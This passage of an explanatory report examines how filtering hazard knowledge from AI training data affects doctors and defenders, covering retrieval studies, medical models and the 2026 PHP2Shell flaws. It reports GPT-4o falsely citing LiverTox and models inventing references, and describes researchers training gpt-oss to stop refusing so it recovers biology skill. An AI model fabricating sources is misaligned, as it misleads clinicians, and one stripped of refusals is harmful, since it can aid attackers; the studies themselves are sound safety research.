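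Rao and colleagues put 25 questions about liver injury to six systems. Four used retrieval, and the other two were GPT-4o answering from memory, one with no special instructions and one told to rely only on LiverTox. Three liver specialists scored the answers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which system had written each one.

| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Answers with invented or wrong statements |
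|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 4.58 | 4.26 | None |
| Claude 3 Opus with retrieval | 4.40 | 4.10 | None |
| Claude 3 Haiku with retrieval | 4.30 | 3.98 | None |
| Mistral-7B with retrieval | 3.78 | 3.56 | None |
| GPT-4o from memory | 3.64 | 3.50 | Several |
| GPT-4o from memory, told to rely on LiverTox | 3.24 | 3.36 | Several |

The search found the right drug entry every time. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model run on the researchers' own equipment, did about as well with retrieval as the far larger GPT-4o did without it. This is encouraging for a rural crew or clinic that can only run a small model offline.

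In the last row, GPT-4o was told to use LiverTox but was given no passages from it. It wrote that "according to the LiverTox database" the epilepsy drug phenytoin has a likelihood score of C for liver injury. The correct score is A, which means a well-known cause. An answer can cite a respected source that the model never consulted, and a doctor in a hurry may not notice.

The study favours retrieval in some ways. The specialists checked answers against LiverTox and counted any statement not found there as invented, even if it might have been correct. The sample answers all concern a named drug, which makes the search easy. For any one system, 25 answers without an invention are also statistically compatible with a true invention rate as high as 11%.

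Responders to chemical spills could benefit in the same way, judging by how poorly models do from memory. In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) tested six models without retrieval on hazardous materials from the Guidebook. For 100 of the chemicals, they asked for advice on six subjects, including first aid, protective clothing and spills, and used another AI model to compare the answers with the Guidebook. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.7%. Where the Guidebook gives a number, such as an evacuation distance, the models produced a number of the right kind in only 20% of cases. When GPT-4o gave one, its error averaged twice the correct value, so it might give 300 metres where the correct distance is 100. One chemistry model's figures were off by a factor of about 120, and were mostly too high.

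These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But the missing numbers are all in the Guidebook, a free 400-page book, and Surana and colleagues propose connecting models to the full text as a next step. Their scores show how far the models fall short, but not how much retrieval would improve them.

### When retrieval misleads the model

The largest expert check of medical retrieval had less favourable results than the LiverTox study. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieval on 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

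The search returned 16 passages for each question. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any fact that the experts considered essential, and for 31% of the questions none did. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

In one error, GPT-4o called 400 milligrams the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a study it cited had used that amount, although the study wasn't about safety. In another, a search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Retrieval also made the models leave out essential facts. When the search found no support for such a fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% without retrieval.

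Citations help only if somebody checks them. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* presents the ability to trace an answer to its source as a main advantage of retrieval. In the experts' review, however, more than half of the retrieved passages the two models cited were irrelevant. Llama also added its own references, and 77% of those the researchers checked could not be verified to exist.

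Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. The model first wrote down its preliminary reasoning, which guided the search, and a separate filter removed irrelevant passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases, Llama scored 5 percentage points higher with both fixes than with no retrieval. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in that comparison, scored 5 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, and still about 1 point lower with both fixes.

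The researchers' explanation is that strong models already know most of what is in the collection, so the passages add little and the irrelevant ones still distract. A filtered model lacks knowledge of hazards, which is where retrieval should help most, and it has less knowledge of its own for the passages to displace. GPT-5.4's losses are therefore a poor guide to how well a filtered model would answer a question about nerve agents.

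The first repair may work badly for a filtered model, though. In one case, a sick child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection. The model's preliminary reasoning favoured parvovirus, a common childhood virus, so the search looked for parvovirus and missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis. A model trained without text on a hazard is likely to make this mistake more often, because its first guess will be a disease it knows. A developer could reduce the problem by leaving the search component unfiltered. A model like BioBERT can match symptoms to a passage on poisoning but can't write instructions.

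The choice of documents also matters. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that adding retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's score on a set of Swedish medical questions from 52% to 66%, but its developers warn that they knew what kinds of questions to expect when they picked the texts. People assembling a hazard collection can't know which emergency it will be needed for. A collection can also be too narrow. In tests by Kim and colleagues, using only medical reference works or only Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the published cases, while a mixed collection raised it. A hospital that plans to use retrieval should follow their advice to compare the same model with and without it on the hospital's own kind of cases, and to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the collection changes.

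### Three chances multiplied

A defender gets the right answer through retrieval only if three things go well in turn:

P(success) = P(right question) × P(right passage, given the question) × P(correct reading, given the passage).

A question is "right" here if it names the hazard or includes the detail that points to it. The numbers below are invented to show how the product behaves.

| User | Right question | Right passage | Correct reading | Overall |
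|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hazmat officer who knows the substance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 86% |
| A doctor who suspects poison but doesn't know which | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
| A doctor who thinks it is food poisoning | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7% |

The invented 0.80 for the passage lies between two measured results, the 69% of questions for which Kim and colleagues' search found anything relevant and the 100% in the LiverTox study. The first factor depends on the person and the circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* points out that patients' accounts often lack the substance, the dose or the time, so even a doctor who suspects poison may have little to type in.

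In the last row, perfect search and perfect reading would raise the total only from 7% to 10%. The doctors in Goiânia were in this position for two weeks. A search for "vomiting and swollen hand after a meal" would have returned passages on food allergy, and a filtered model would have read them correctly and given the same diagnosis as the doctors.

The counterfactual loss follows from the same figures. Suppose an unfiltered model, working from memory, would recognise the hazard in 60% of cases like the doctor's in the last row. Filtering would then lower recognition by 53 percentage points, even with retrieval. For the hazmat officer, an unfiltered model working from memory might be right only 80% of the time because it mixes up old and new distances. A filtered model with retrieval would do 6 points better, so the loss would be negative.

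One remedy is to search the hazard collection automatically with the whole case record, so that the doctor doesn't need to suspect anything. If that raised the first factor from 0.10 to 0.40, the overall figure would rise from 7% to 29%. The search would also raise false alarms. If one patient in 1,000 with vomiting had a serious poisoning, and the search flagged 29% of those patients and 5% of the others, doctors would see about 170 false alarms for every real case it flagged.

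### What retrieval restores and what it may not

Retrieval works best for restoring facts written down in one place, such as an antidote's dose, an exposure limit or an evacuation distance. For these facts, a filtered model with an up-to-date collection of vetted sources can be more reliable than an unfiltered model without one. An editor can also correct a figure in the collection for every user at once.

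Recognizing a hazard from scattered signs is different, because no single passage contains the answer until somebody has connected the signs. A model can be trained to do this. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* (2026) describes DeToxR, a small model that uses an account of what happened and the clinical findings to suggest which of 14 classes of toxin are involved. Its developers rewarded it during training for correct predictions, and it did better than language models without that training. The skill is in its parameters, which hazard filtering would affect, and adding documents to a search index wouldn't necessarily reproduce it.

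Better retrieval didn't reduce missed diagnoses in Kim and colleagues' study either. On 40 real dermatology cases, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis six times each with no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and the repaired version.

Sources can also conflict, which the open-book test excluded by design. Some conflicts are easy to fix. If a collection holds both the 2000 and the 2024 ammonia tables, its editors can delete the older one. Other conflicts reflect real disagreement, such as the uncertainty over how to treat bone-marrow failure after the Goiânia accident. A specialist weighs two papers partly by knowing how such studies tend to go wrong, but a filtered model has read little else on the subject and may rely on the passage that best matches the wording of the question.

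Troubleshooting probably suffers too, although none of these studies measured it. In Goiânia, W.F. wrongly assumed that his first radiation meter was broken. A filtered model connected to the meter's manual could have reinforced his mistake by listing the faults that send the needle to the end of the scale. To suggest that the meter was working, the model would have needed information about how strong an unshielded radiotherapy source is, and something to prompt it to raise that possibility.

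## Medical and biological AI models and the knowledge they keep

Retrieval can give a filtered model facts, but recognising a hazard from scattered signs depends much more on what the model learned in training. A doctor who needs a model that can do this might turn to one built for medicine, but many medical models are adapted from general models and can have the same gaps.

### Three ways to build a medical model

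A developer can train a finished general model further on medical text, but anything a filter kept out of the general model stays missing unless the new text covers it. Thousands of exam questions on heart failure won't teach a model about nerve agents, but toxicology case reports might.

A model trained from scratch on medical text does not inherit gaps from an earlier model. Medical journals have published a good deal on poisoning, radiation injury and anthrax, including the reports on the Tokyo and Brentwood patients. But training from scratch costs much more than adapting an existing model, and a model trained only on journals may misinterpret the way patients and ambulance crews describe what they see. The developer could also introduce new gaps by filtering the journals.

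The quickest option is to give an unmodified general model a library of medical sources to search. The library can supply missing facts, but the model's knowledge gaps still affect how it searches and interprets the results.

### MedGemma, OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians

Google made MedGemma, a family of open-weight models, by further training its general model Gemma 3. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists medical text, question-and-answer pairs, patient records and images such as chest X-rays among the added material. The training improved performance in mainstream medicine. On MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, the text-only version with 27 billion parameters scored 87.7%, against 74.9% for Gemma 3 at the same size. The 4-billion-parameter version also beat its base model on MedQA, but scored slightly lower on questions about patients' records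 (67.6% against the base model's 70.9%).

Maiwald and colleagues note that Google filters Gemma's training data, so MedGemma started with whatever gaps that filter left. An average exam score can't show whether the medical training filled them, and neither can the safety tests that Google lists, which cover child safety, violent and hateful content, bias, and general medical harms such as inaccurate information. Anyone who accepts Google's terms can download MedGemma and run it offline, so a clinic could train it further on its own toxicology texts.

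OpenEvidence runs a medical search engine and chatbot for American clinicians. The company describes its product as trained only on medical journals and other medical data, "instead of being trained on the entire Internet". This suggests training from scratch, but OpenEvidence could also describe the product this way if it had further trained another company's general model on journals. In that case, the product would have inherited that model's gaps.

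OpenEvidence released four models in September 2026, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Osler, the default, answers in under five seconds. Sackett takes about 30 seconds and is more likely to ask the doctor for clarification, and Snow spends five minutes on several rounds of searching. A doctor whose patient has stopped breathing would have time only for Osler, while a health department investigating a cluster of cases could wait for Snow. Darwin, the model for the hardest cases, is available only to partner institutions and researchers.

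By September, 1.12 million US clinicians with verified licences were using OpenEvidence, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that the company now offers to connect the service to a whole hospital system's patient records for free. People without the right licence can't use it, and UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* notes that this excludes medical librarians.

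ChatGPT for Clinicians is a general model that searches medical studies, clinical guidelines and public health guidance, and cites what it finds. It ran on GPT-5.4 at launch, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* says the service is free for American physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists once an outside company has checked their licence, but doesn't list paramedics or other nurses.

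The library and other additions seem to help. Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows* reports that GPT-5.4 with these additions scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test of clinicians' tasks. GPT-5.4 alone scored lower, as did answers written by physicians.

OpenAI's guide to the service doesn't mention filtering the model's training data. Since the company reused its GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss, it may well have filtered GPT-5.4's data in a similar way. A licence check would also let a laboratory give doctors a model with more hazard knowledge than the public one. Maiwald and colleagues note that both models could come from the same training run if the hazard knowledge is stored in a removable part. The guide describes extra features for verified clinicians but no such model.

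### What gpt-oss's health scores cover

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are a useful test because OpenAI filtered their training data and published their health scores. These are the results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, realistic health conversations | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus, a subset that several physicians validated | 89.9 | 82.6 |

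The larger model clearly beat GPT-4o and o4-mini on the first two tests. A clinic with an ordinary laptop benefits less because the larger model needs a data-centre chip, so the clinic can run only the smaller one, which works in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI says neither model is intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The scores are totals for all kinds of health conversation, with no separate figures for rare hazards, and OpenAI published none for an unfiltered version of the same model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest substitute, a comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities. OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability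 would predict, so the halving evidently had little effect on its performance. The comparison is weaker evidence about the CBRN filter, because OpenAI may have used that filter for o4-mini too.

Another result suggests that the filter was mild. The released gpt-oss model scored zero on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology and web searching, it beat the human experts' score. Some of that improvement came from the extra training, but a model with a deep gap in its knowledge would probably not have scored so high. The health scores therefore measure how a model performs after a filter that left much of the subject in place, and a stricter filter could make a model less useful to doctors.

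### How an exam score can hide a gap

Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly in OpenEvidence's test. The general models missed between two and six questions each, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. A doctor therefore gains almost nothing on ordinary medical exam questions by choosing the specialized model.

A model could score this high and still have a serious gap in its knowledge. Suppose seven of the 660 questions concerned nerve agents, radiation injury or similar hazards, and a filter had left a model guessing among four options on each. It would miss about five of them, and if it answered everything else correctly, it would score 99.2%, the same as Gemini. Nothing suggests that Gemini's mistakes were of this kind, but the total score alone can't rule that out.

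Exams also differ from what doctors ask. A study in the medical journal JAMA analysed 271 million questions that American clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. According to a summary on the French-language site IA médicale, *OpenEvidence* (2026), 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis, although most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. An emergency doctor asking about an unfamiliar poison is in that position, and is less likely to notice a wrong answer. (Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.)

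Other tests measure whether a model recognises urgency. An earlier benchmark found that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence was more cautious in a similar test. Such caution would have helped Joseph Curseen, the Brentwood postal worker whom a hospital sent home with undetected anthrax. But he would still have needed someone to think of anthrax, or at least to give him an antibiotic that worked against it.

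### A test of medical models on rare hazards

None of the scores above separates poisoning, radiation injury, nerve-agent treatment or rare infections from the rest of medicine. Researchers can measure performance on such topics separately, as the developers of DeToxR did for classes of toxin. To find out how much filtering reduces that performance, they would have to compare filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model after giving both the same medical training.

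The cases could come from real patient records, mixed with common illnesses that look similar, such as food allergy beside early radiation sickness. Each model would see a case three times:

1. with only the first complaint, to see whether it suspects a hazard or asks a question that would reveal one;
2. with the telling detail added, such as a dismantled radiotherapy machine or a job in a mail centre;
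3. with the hazard named, to see whether it gives the right treatment and dose.

Toxicologists and infectious-disease specialists would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would also count how often each model suggested a rare hazard for a patient with an ordinary illness, since a model that suggested anthrax for every patient would do well on the first step. Repeating the test with access to a medical library would show how much of the loss retrieval can offset.

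The test would need only about 80 cases for each hazard to give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 80% correct to 60%. Fewer might be enough because both models answer the same cases. The test covers only recognition and treatment, so it involves no dangerous material. The main obstacle is training the pair of models. Outside researchers can afford to train small pairs, as Rathi and Radford did, but only a large developer could train a pair as large as the models doctors now use.

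### How much training brings the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford (January 2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazard knowledge, and found that filtering individual tokens took more retraining to undo than dropping whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (November 2026) also removed medicine, by dropping the most medical fifth of the training text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model, with a billion parameters, needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. They also trained a model while regularly adjusting its parameters throughout pretraining to make medical text less probable. That model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

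A company training a medical model would normally add far more text than either amount. However, predicting the text of papers is easier than treating patients, and the model that had been pushed away from medicine still did worse on medical questions than the ordinary filtered one when the experiment ended. Larger general models may also need much more text. The 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* took up to 305 million tokens to recover, though Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100.

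That price applies only if somebody already has the right training text. A poison centre could perhaps assemble it from case reports and treatment guidelines, but it would then have to check that the retrained model gave safe advice. It could retrain only an open-weight model, such as MedGemma, and would have to do so well before an emergency.

### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

A public health laboratory might use a model trained on protein or DNA sequences to estimate whether a mutation in a new virus is likely to matter. Evo 2, one such model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

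In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, published the most detailed study of what such filters do. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as laboratory experiments and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average score on 31 viral datasets by 0.124 and made practically no difference on 186 non-viral datasets.

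The filter was selective, but its effect varied widely among viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the drop and were the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss. The average change for the influenza family was only 0.018. A flu laboratory might hardly notice the filter, at least on this task, while an HIV laboratory would. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

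Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. An HIV laboratory could easily afford that, though the retrained model's predictions for non-viral proteins were slightly worse. Training the filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap on viral ones, but an unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better. If language models behave similarly, general medical training like MedGemma's might restore part of what a hazard filter removed, even without any text on the hazards.

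Most laboratories won't have to restore missing knowledge to a model, because few biological models are filtered. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological models that aren't language models, compared with 95% of leading language models. A virologist who finds Evo 2 weak on a particular virus can usually look for another model. An emergency doctor who relies on a leading language model has fewer alternatives, although many language model safeguards act on the model's answers and leave its knowledge intact.

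## The PHP security flaws of October 2026: what defenders use without an AI that knows attacks

System administrators have to learn about new hazards every week because attackers keep looking for new mistakes in particular programs, whereas a doctor's knowledge of nerve agents stays useful for decades. Security teams rely on public lists, alerts and tools that spread news of each mistake quickly. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP severely strained that system.

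PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites, including every site built with WordPress. The flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The attacker could then read files and databases, change the site's pages or send spam from the server, according to Meduza's *Two critical PHP vulnerabilities threaten websites worldwide*.

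### From a 2024 audit to an emergency

An outside audit found one of the two flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes why nobody fixed it. PHP's security team made decisions by consensus, and every repair it considered risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, so the work kept stalling. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for security work.

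Word of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. The PHP team released the fixes on Wednesday 21 October, and security agencies told organisations to install them at once or go offline. Many went offline, and TVP World's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists shutdowns of banking, airline, rail, tax and government services. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services down until it could update them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

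### One operator's Wednesday

Suppose one person with no security training looks after a small museum's website, a WordPress site on a rented server.

The operator learns two identifiers from the morning's news, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a worldwide numbering scheme for known flaws. The operator can search for a CVE number to confirm that a news story, a supplier's notice and a scanner's warning all concern the same flaw, though the number itself contains no advice.

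The operator next wants to know how serious the flaws are and which versions they affect. The usual source is the National Vulnerability Database, where the US standards institute NIST adds a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE entries. On 21 October, a same-day alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, was quicker. CISA said that the flaws affected every PHP installation that handles web requests, and named the four fixed versions, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026).

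Operators took longer to find out what to do about a particular server. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On a rented server, the hosting company or the maker of the operating system often supplies the update. PHP also runs inside other products, whose makers publish their own notices. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Cisco listed several affected products, including a log-in gateway, and named others that were not affected. Oracle was still adding products to its list five days after the fixes came out.

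Before the fixes came out, people online suggested changing a few PHP settings as a stopgap. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of these suggestions, along with a reply from Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, who said that updating was the only real protection. An unfiltered AI model would have had no advantage, because its training ended before anyone published the flaws and it would have needed to search the web for advice, as a filtered model would.

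The operator installs the update and checks the version number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) warns that this number can mislead. A fully updated server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common operating system, still reports PHP 8.3.6, although the PHP team's fixed release is 8.3.36, because Ubuntu's maintainers add security fixes to the older version instead of replacing it. The operator has to compare the package number with Ubuntu's own security notice, and a simple scanner that checks only the PHP version can raise a false alarm. Any AI model that knows ordinary system administration could explain this, even if its developer had removed text about attacks.

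### Checking whether someone had already got in

An update fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes.

ATT&CK, a free catalogue from the American nonprofit MITRE, describes what attackers do at each stage of a break-in, so it can help the operator know what to look for. One entry, *Server Software Component* (2019), covers web shells, which are scripts that an intruder leaves on a web server as a way back in. The operator learns from it that an unfamiliar script among the site's files may be a sign of a break-in.

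Detection rules automate the search. Bencherchali, Tait and Erdogan (2026) published a set for PHP2Shell in *Analytics Story* on 22 October, one day after the fixes. The rules search a server's records for suspicious requests, telltale errors and programs that a web server would not normally start. They wrote the rules for a commercial product made by their employer, Splunk. The museum probably doesn't own this product and may not keep the necessary records. A managed security service, which monitors its customers' systems for a fee, could run such rules if the museum could afford it.

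The information was free to everyone in October, but acting on it took staff, and this was the main inequality. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that large organisations with dedicated teams were updating immediately, while small and medium businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

### Conflicting reports of successful attacks

Over the following week, the operator would have read conflicting reports about whether attackers were exploiting the flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. Japanese banks had taken services offline anyway.

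Part of the confusion came from the word "exploitation". Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, said that some companies meant skilled, targeted attacks, while others were counting mass attempts with code that worked only in a laboratory (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Two well-known security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims.

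Better evidence came from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack. By the morning of 26 October, one network of decoys and sensors had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his decoys, which he had set up to make attacks easier. These break-ins showed that attackers had working code, but not that it would work on most websites.

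CISA added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue that evening and gave federal agencies until Thursday to fix them. Security teams use this catalogue to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first. But a CISA spokesperson confirmed to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, that the agency counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. An entry therefore means that someone is trying to exploit the flaw, but a small operator can't tell from the entry how likely an attack is to work.

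On 29 October the security company Dream reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to break into 24 firewalls, which are devices meant to protect a network. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Greig (2026) adds in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that most of these break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October. On the 23rd, dozens of experts were still saying, based on what they could see, that no attack had worked, but the public record was nearly a week behind the attacks.

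An operator who waited for confirmation before updating would have waited too long, even though the museum was an unlikely target. Most websites were unharmed, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of harm doesn't settle that question, since the shutdowns and hurried updates may have helped protect those websites.

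Many servers remained exposed. The scanning company Censys counted about 1 million internet-facing PHP services with a fixed version on 22 October and more than 10 million by 27 October, roughly a quarter of the 42 million total. The true share may be higher if Censys misread servers like the Ubuntu one. But experts told Greig that millions of sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them.

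### How dependable the public lists are

The CVE scheme nearly lost its funding in 2025. MITRE, which runs it under a US government contract, warned on 15 April that the contract would expire the next day. CISA then extended it for 11 months. If it had lapsed, companies might have started naming new flaws in incompatible ways, though the old entries would have remained. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May 2025, which gives defenders a partial fallback. The CVE scheme was still working in October 2026, and everyone used the same two CVE numbers for the PHP flaws from the first day.

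NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, fell behind in early 2024 and couldn't catch up, because reports of new flaws more than tripled between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse them all. It now gives priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue and flaws in software that the federal government uses or other critical software. PHP qualifies, but a booking plug-in that a few hundred museums use probably doesn't, so NIST may never add a severity score or a list of affected versions to the plug-in's CVE entry. Specialist security companies partly fill the gap with their own lists of WordPress plug-in flaws.

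AI is likely to make the backlog worse. The PHP flaws have CVE numbers above 109,000, while the CVE program published about 40,000 flaws in all of 2024. MITRE hands out numbers in blocks and some go unused, so they aren't an exact count, but the rise is probably steep.

Free advice for small organisations has also shrunk. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, publishes advisories that match each flaw to ATT&CK and list what to do. It used to run a free warning service for state and local governments with federal money, but that funding ended in September 2025 and members now pay. Some standard advice is also too slow for flaws like these. An earlier CIS advisory on PHP recommends automatic updates "on a monthly, or more frequent, basis", but mass attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began shortly after the fixes came out.

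### What the lists and tools do not replace

All of these resources only cover flaws that somebody has already found. They can't help with a mistake in code that only the museum uses, such as a ticketing form that a volunteer wrote, because it has no CVE number and no company will issue a warning about it. Automatic scanners catch some common errors in such code, but someone who understands how attackers think will find more.

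They are also weak at judging whether a known flaw is dangerous on a particular system. PHP's own developers misjudged one flaw in 2024, when they knew about it but saw no way to exploit it. Experts also disagreed in October 2026. Most of the public attack code failed on normally configured servers because of a standard protection in the operating system, but the security company VulnCheck told Greig that it had privately found a way past that protection. SC Media UK reports that another company, Trail of Bits, had attack code that worked on several common configurations. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation decided an attack using the third flaw would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release. An operator with unusual settings would have had to check them without much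 help.

This judgement matters most to defenders who can't install the update, such as a hospital with an old booking system that no longer receives updates. The hospital must either switch the system off, which harms patients, or keep it running behind a filter that blocks suspicious requests. CISA said such filters might give some temporary protection. To choose well, the hospital needs a person or an AI model that can determine how the attack would work on that system.

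ATT&CK explains what a web shell is, and a detection rule may flag a file that looks like one, but neither can show what a new malicious script did after it arrived. If the script copied the museum's list of donors, the museum may have to notify them. A model with good programming skills can read a short script and describe what it does, but attackers often disguise their code. An analyst who has seen many examples will recognise tricks that a model trained without text on malware might miss.

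### How well AI models do this work

In 2026, specialists at Calif, working with AI, found flaws that PHP's own team had not found in two years. This is evidence of what AI can add, but it is a single success by skilled people, so it doesn't show what the museum's operator could do with the same model.

Contests and tests give broader figures, though models have improved so fast that older figures understate what is possible now. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws, 86% of the total, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Several teams released their systems for free, which makes them a possible substitute for a security team.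 But most of these systems use general language models from the large developers, and they would lose much of their value if those models refused such work or lacked the knowledge.

In CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, a model receives a description of a known flaw and the program's code, and must show that the flaw is real. A defender has to do something similar to decide whether a warning deserves attention. When the researchers first published the test in June 2025, the best system succeeded on 11.9% of 1,507 flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. The models' training data may have included reports of some of these flaws, so a flaw nobody has described would probably be harder.

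Models did much worse on malware in a test that Meta and the security company CrowdStrike published in September 2025. The models read records of what malicious programs had done on a test machine and answered multiple-choice questions with several correct answers. No model got even a third of the questions fully right. Newer models would presumably do better, but the gap between this result and models' success at programming suggests that the two skills improve at different rates.

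Some companies have built open-weight models for security teams. Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025, after further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on security text. Cisco's researchers reported that it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama nearly nine times its size on certain security tasks, mostly answering questions about threats and matching descriptions of flaws to standard categories. A small organisation can run the model on its own equipment, so its records stay private and no outside company can cut off its access. The model could help the museum's operator understand a CVE entry or an ATT&CK code, but those results give no reason to think that it would find an unknown flaw as well as the leading general models.

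### Why attack knowledge is hard to filter out

Dangerous biology documents use specialized terms, so the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist could filter them out without removing most ordinary text. An equivalent list for cyberattacks would include the names of common programming errors, which also appear in textbooks, developer discussions, software update notes, and the manuals that teach programmers to avoid those errors. A model trained without all of these documents would write less secure code, and writing code is one of the main things customers pay for.

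The skills of attackers and defenders overlap even more than their words do. To repair a flaw, a programmer must understand how a program handles unexpected input, find the line that goes wrong and test whether the repair works. An attacker needs most of the same understanding. Dream found that the people behind the firewall break-ins had installed Claude Code, a general programming assistant, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, none of which is a special hacking tool.

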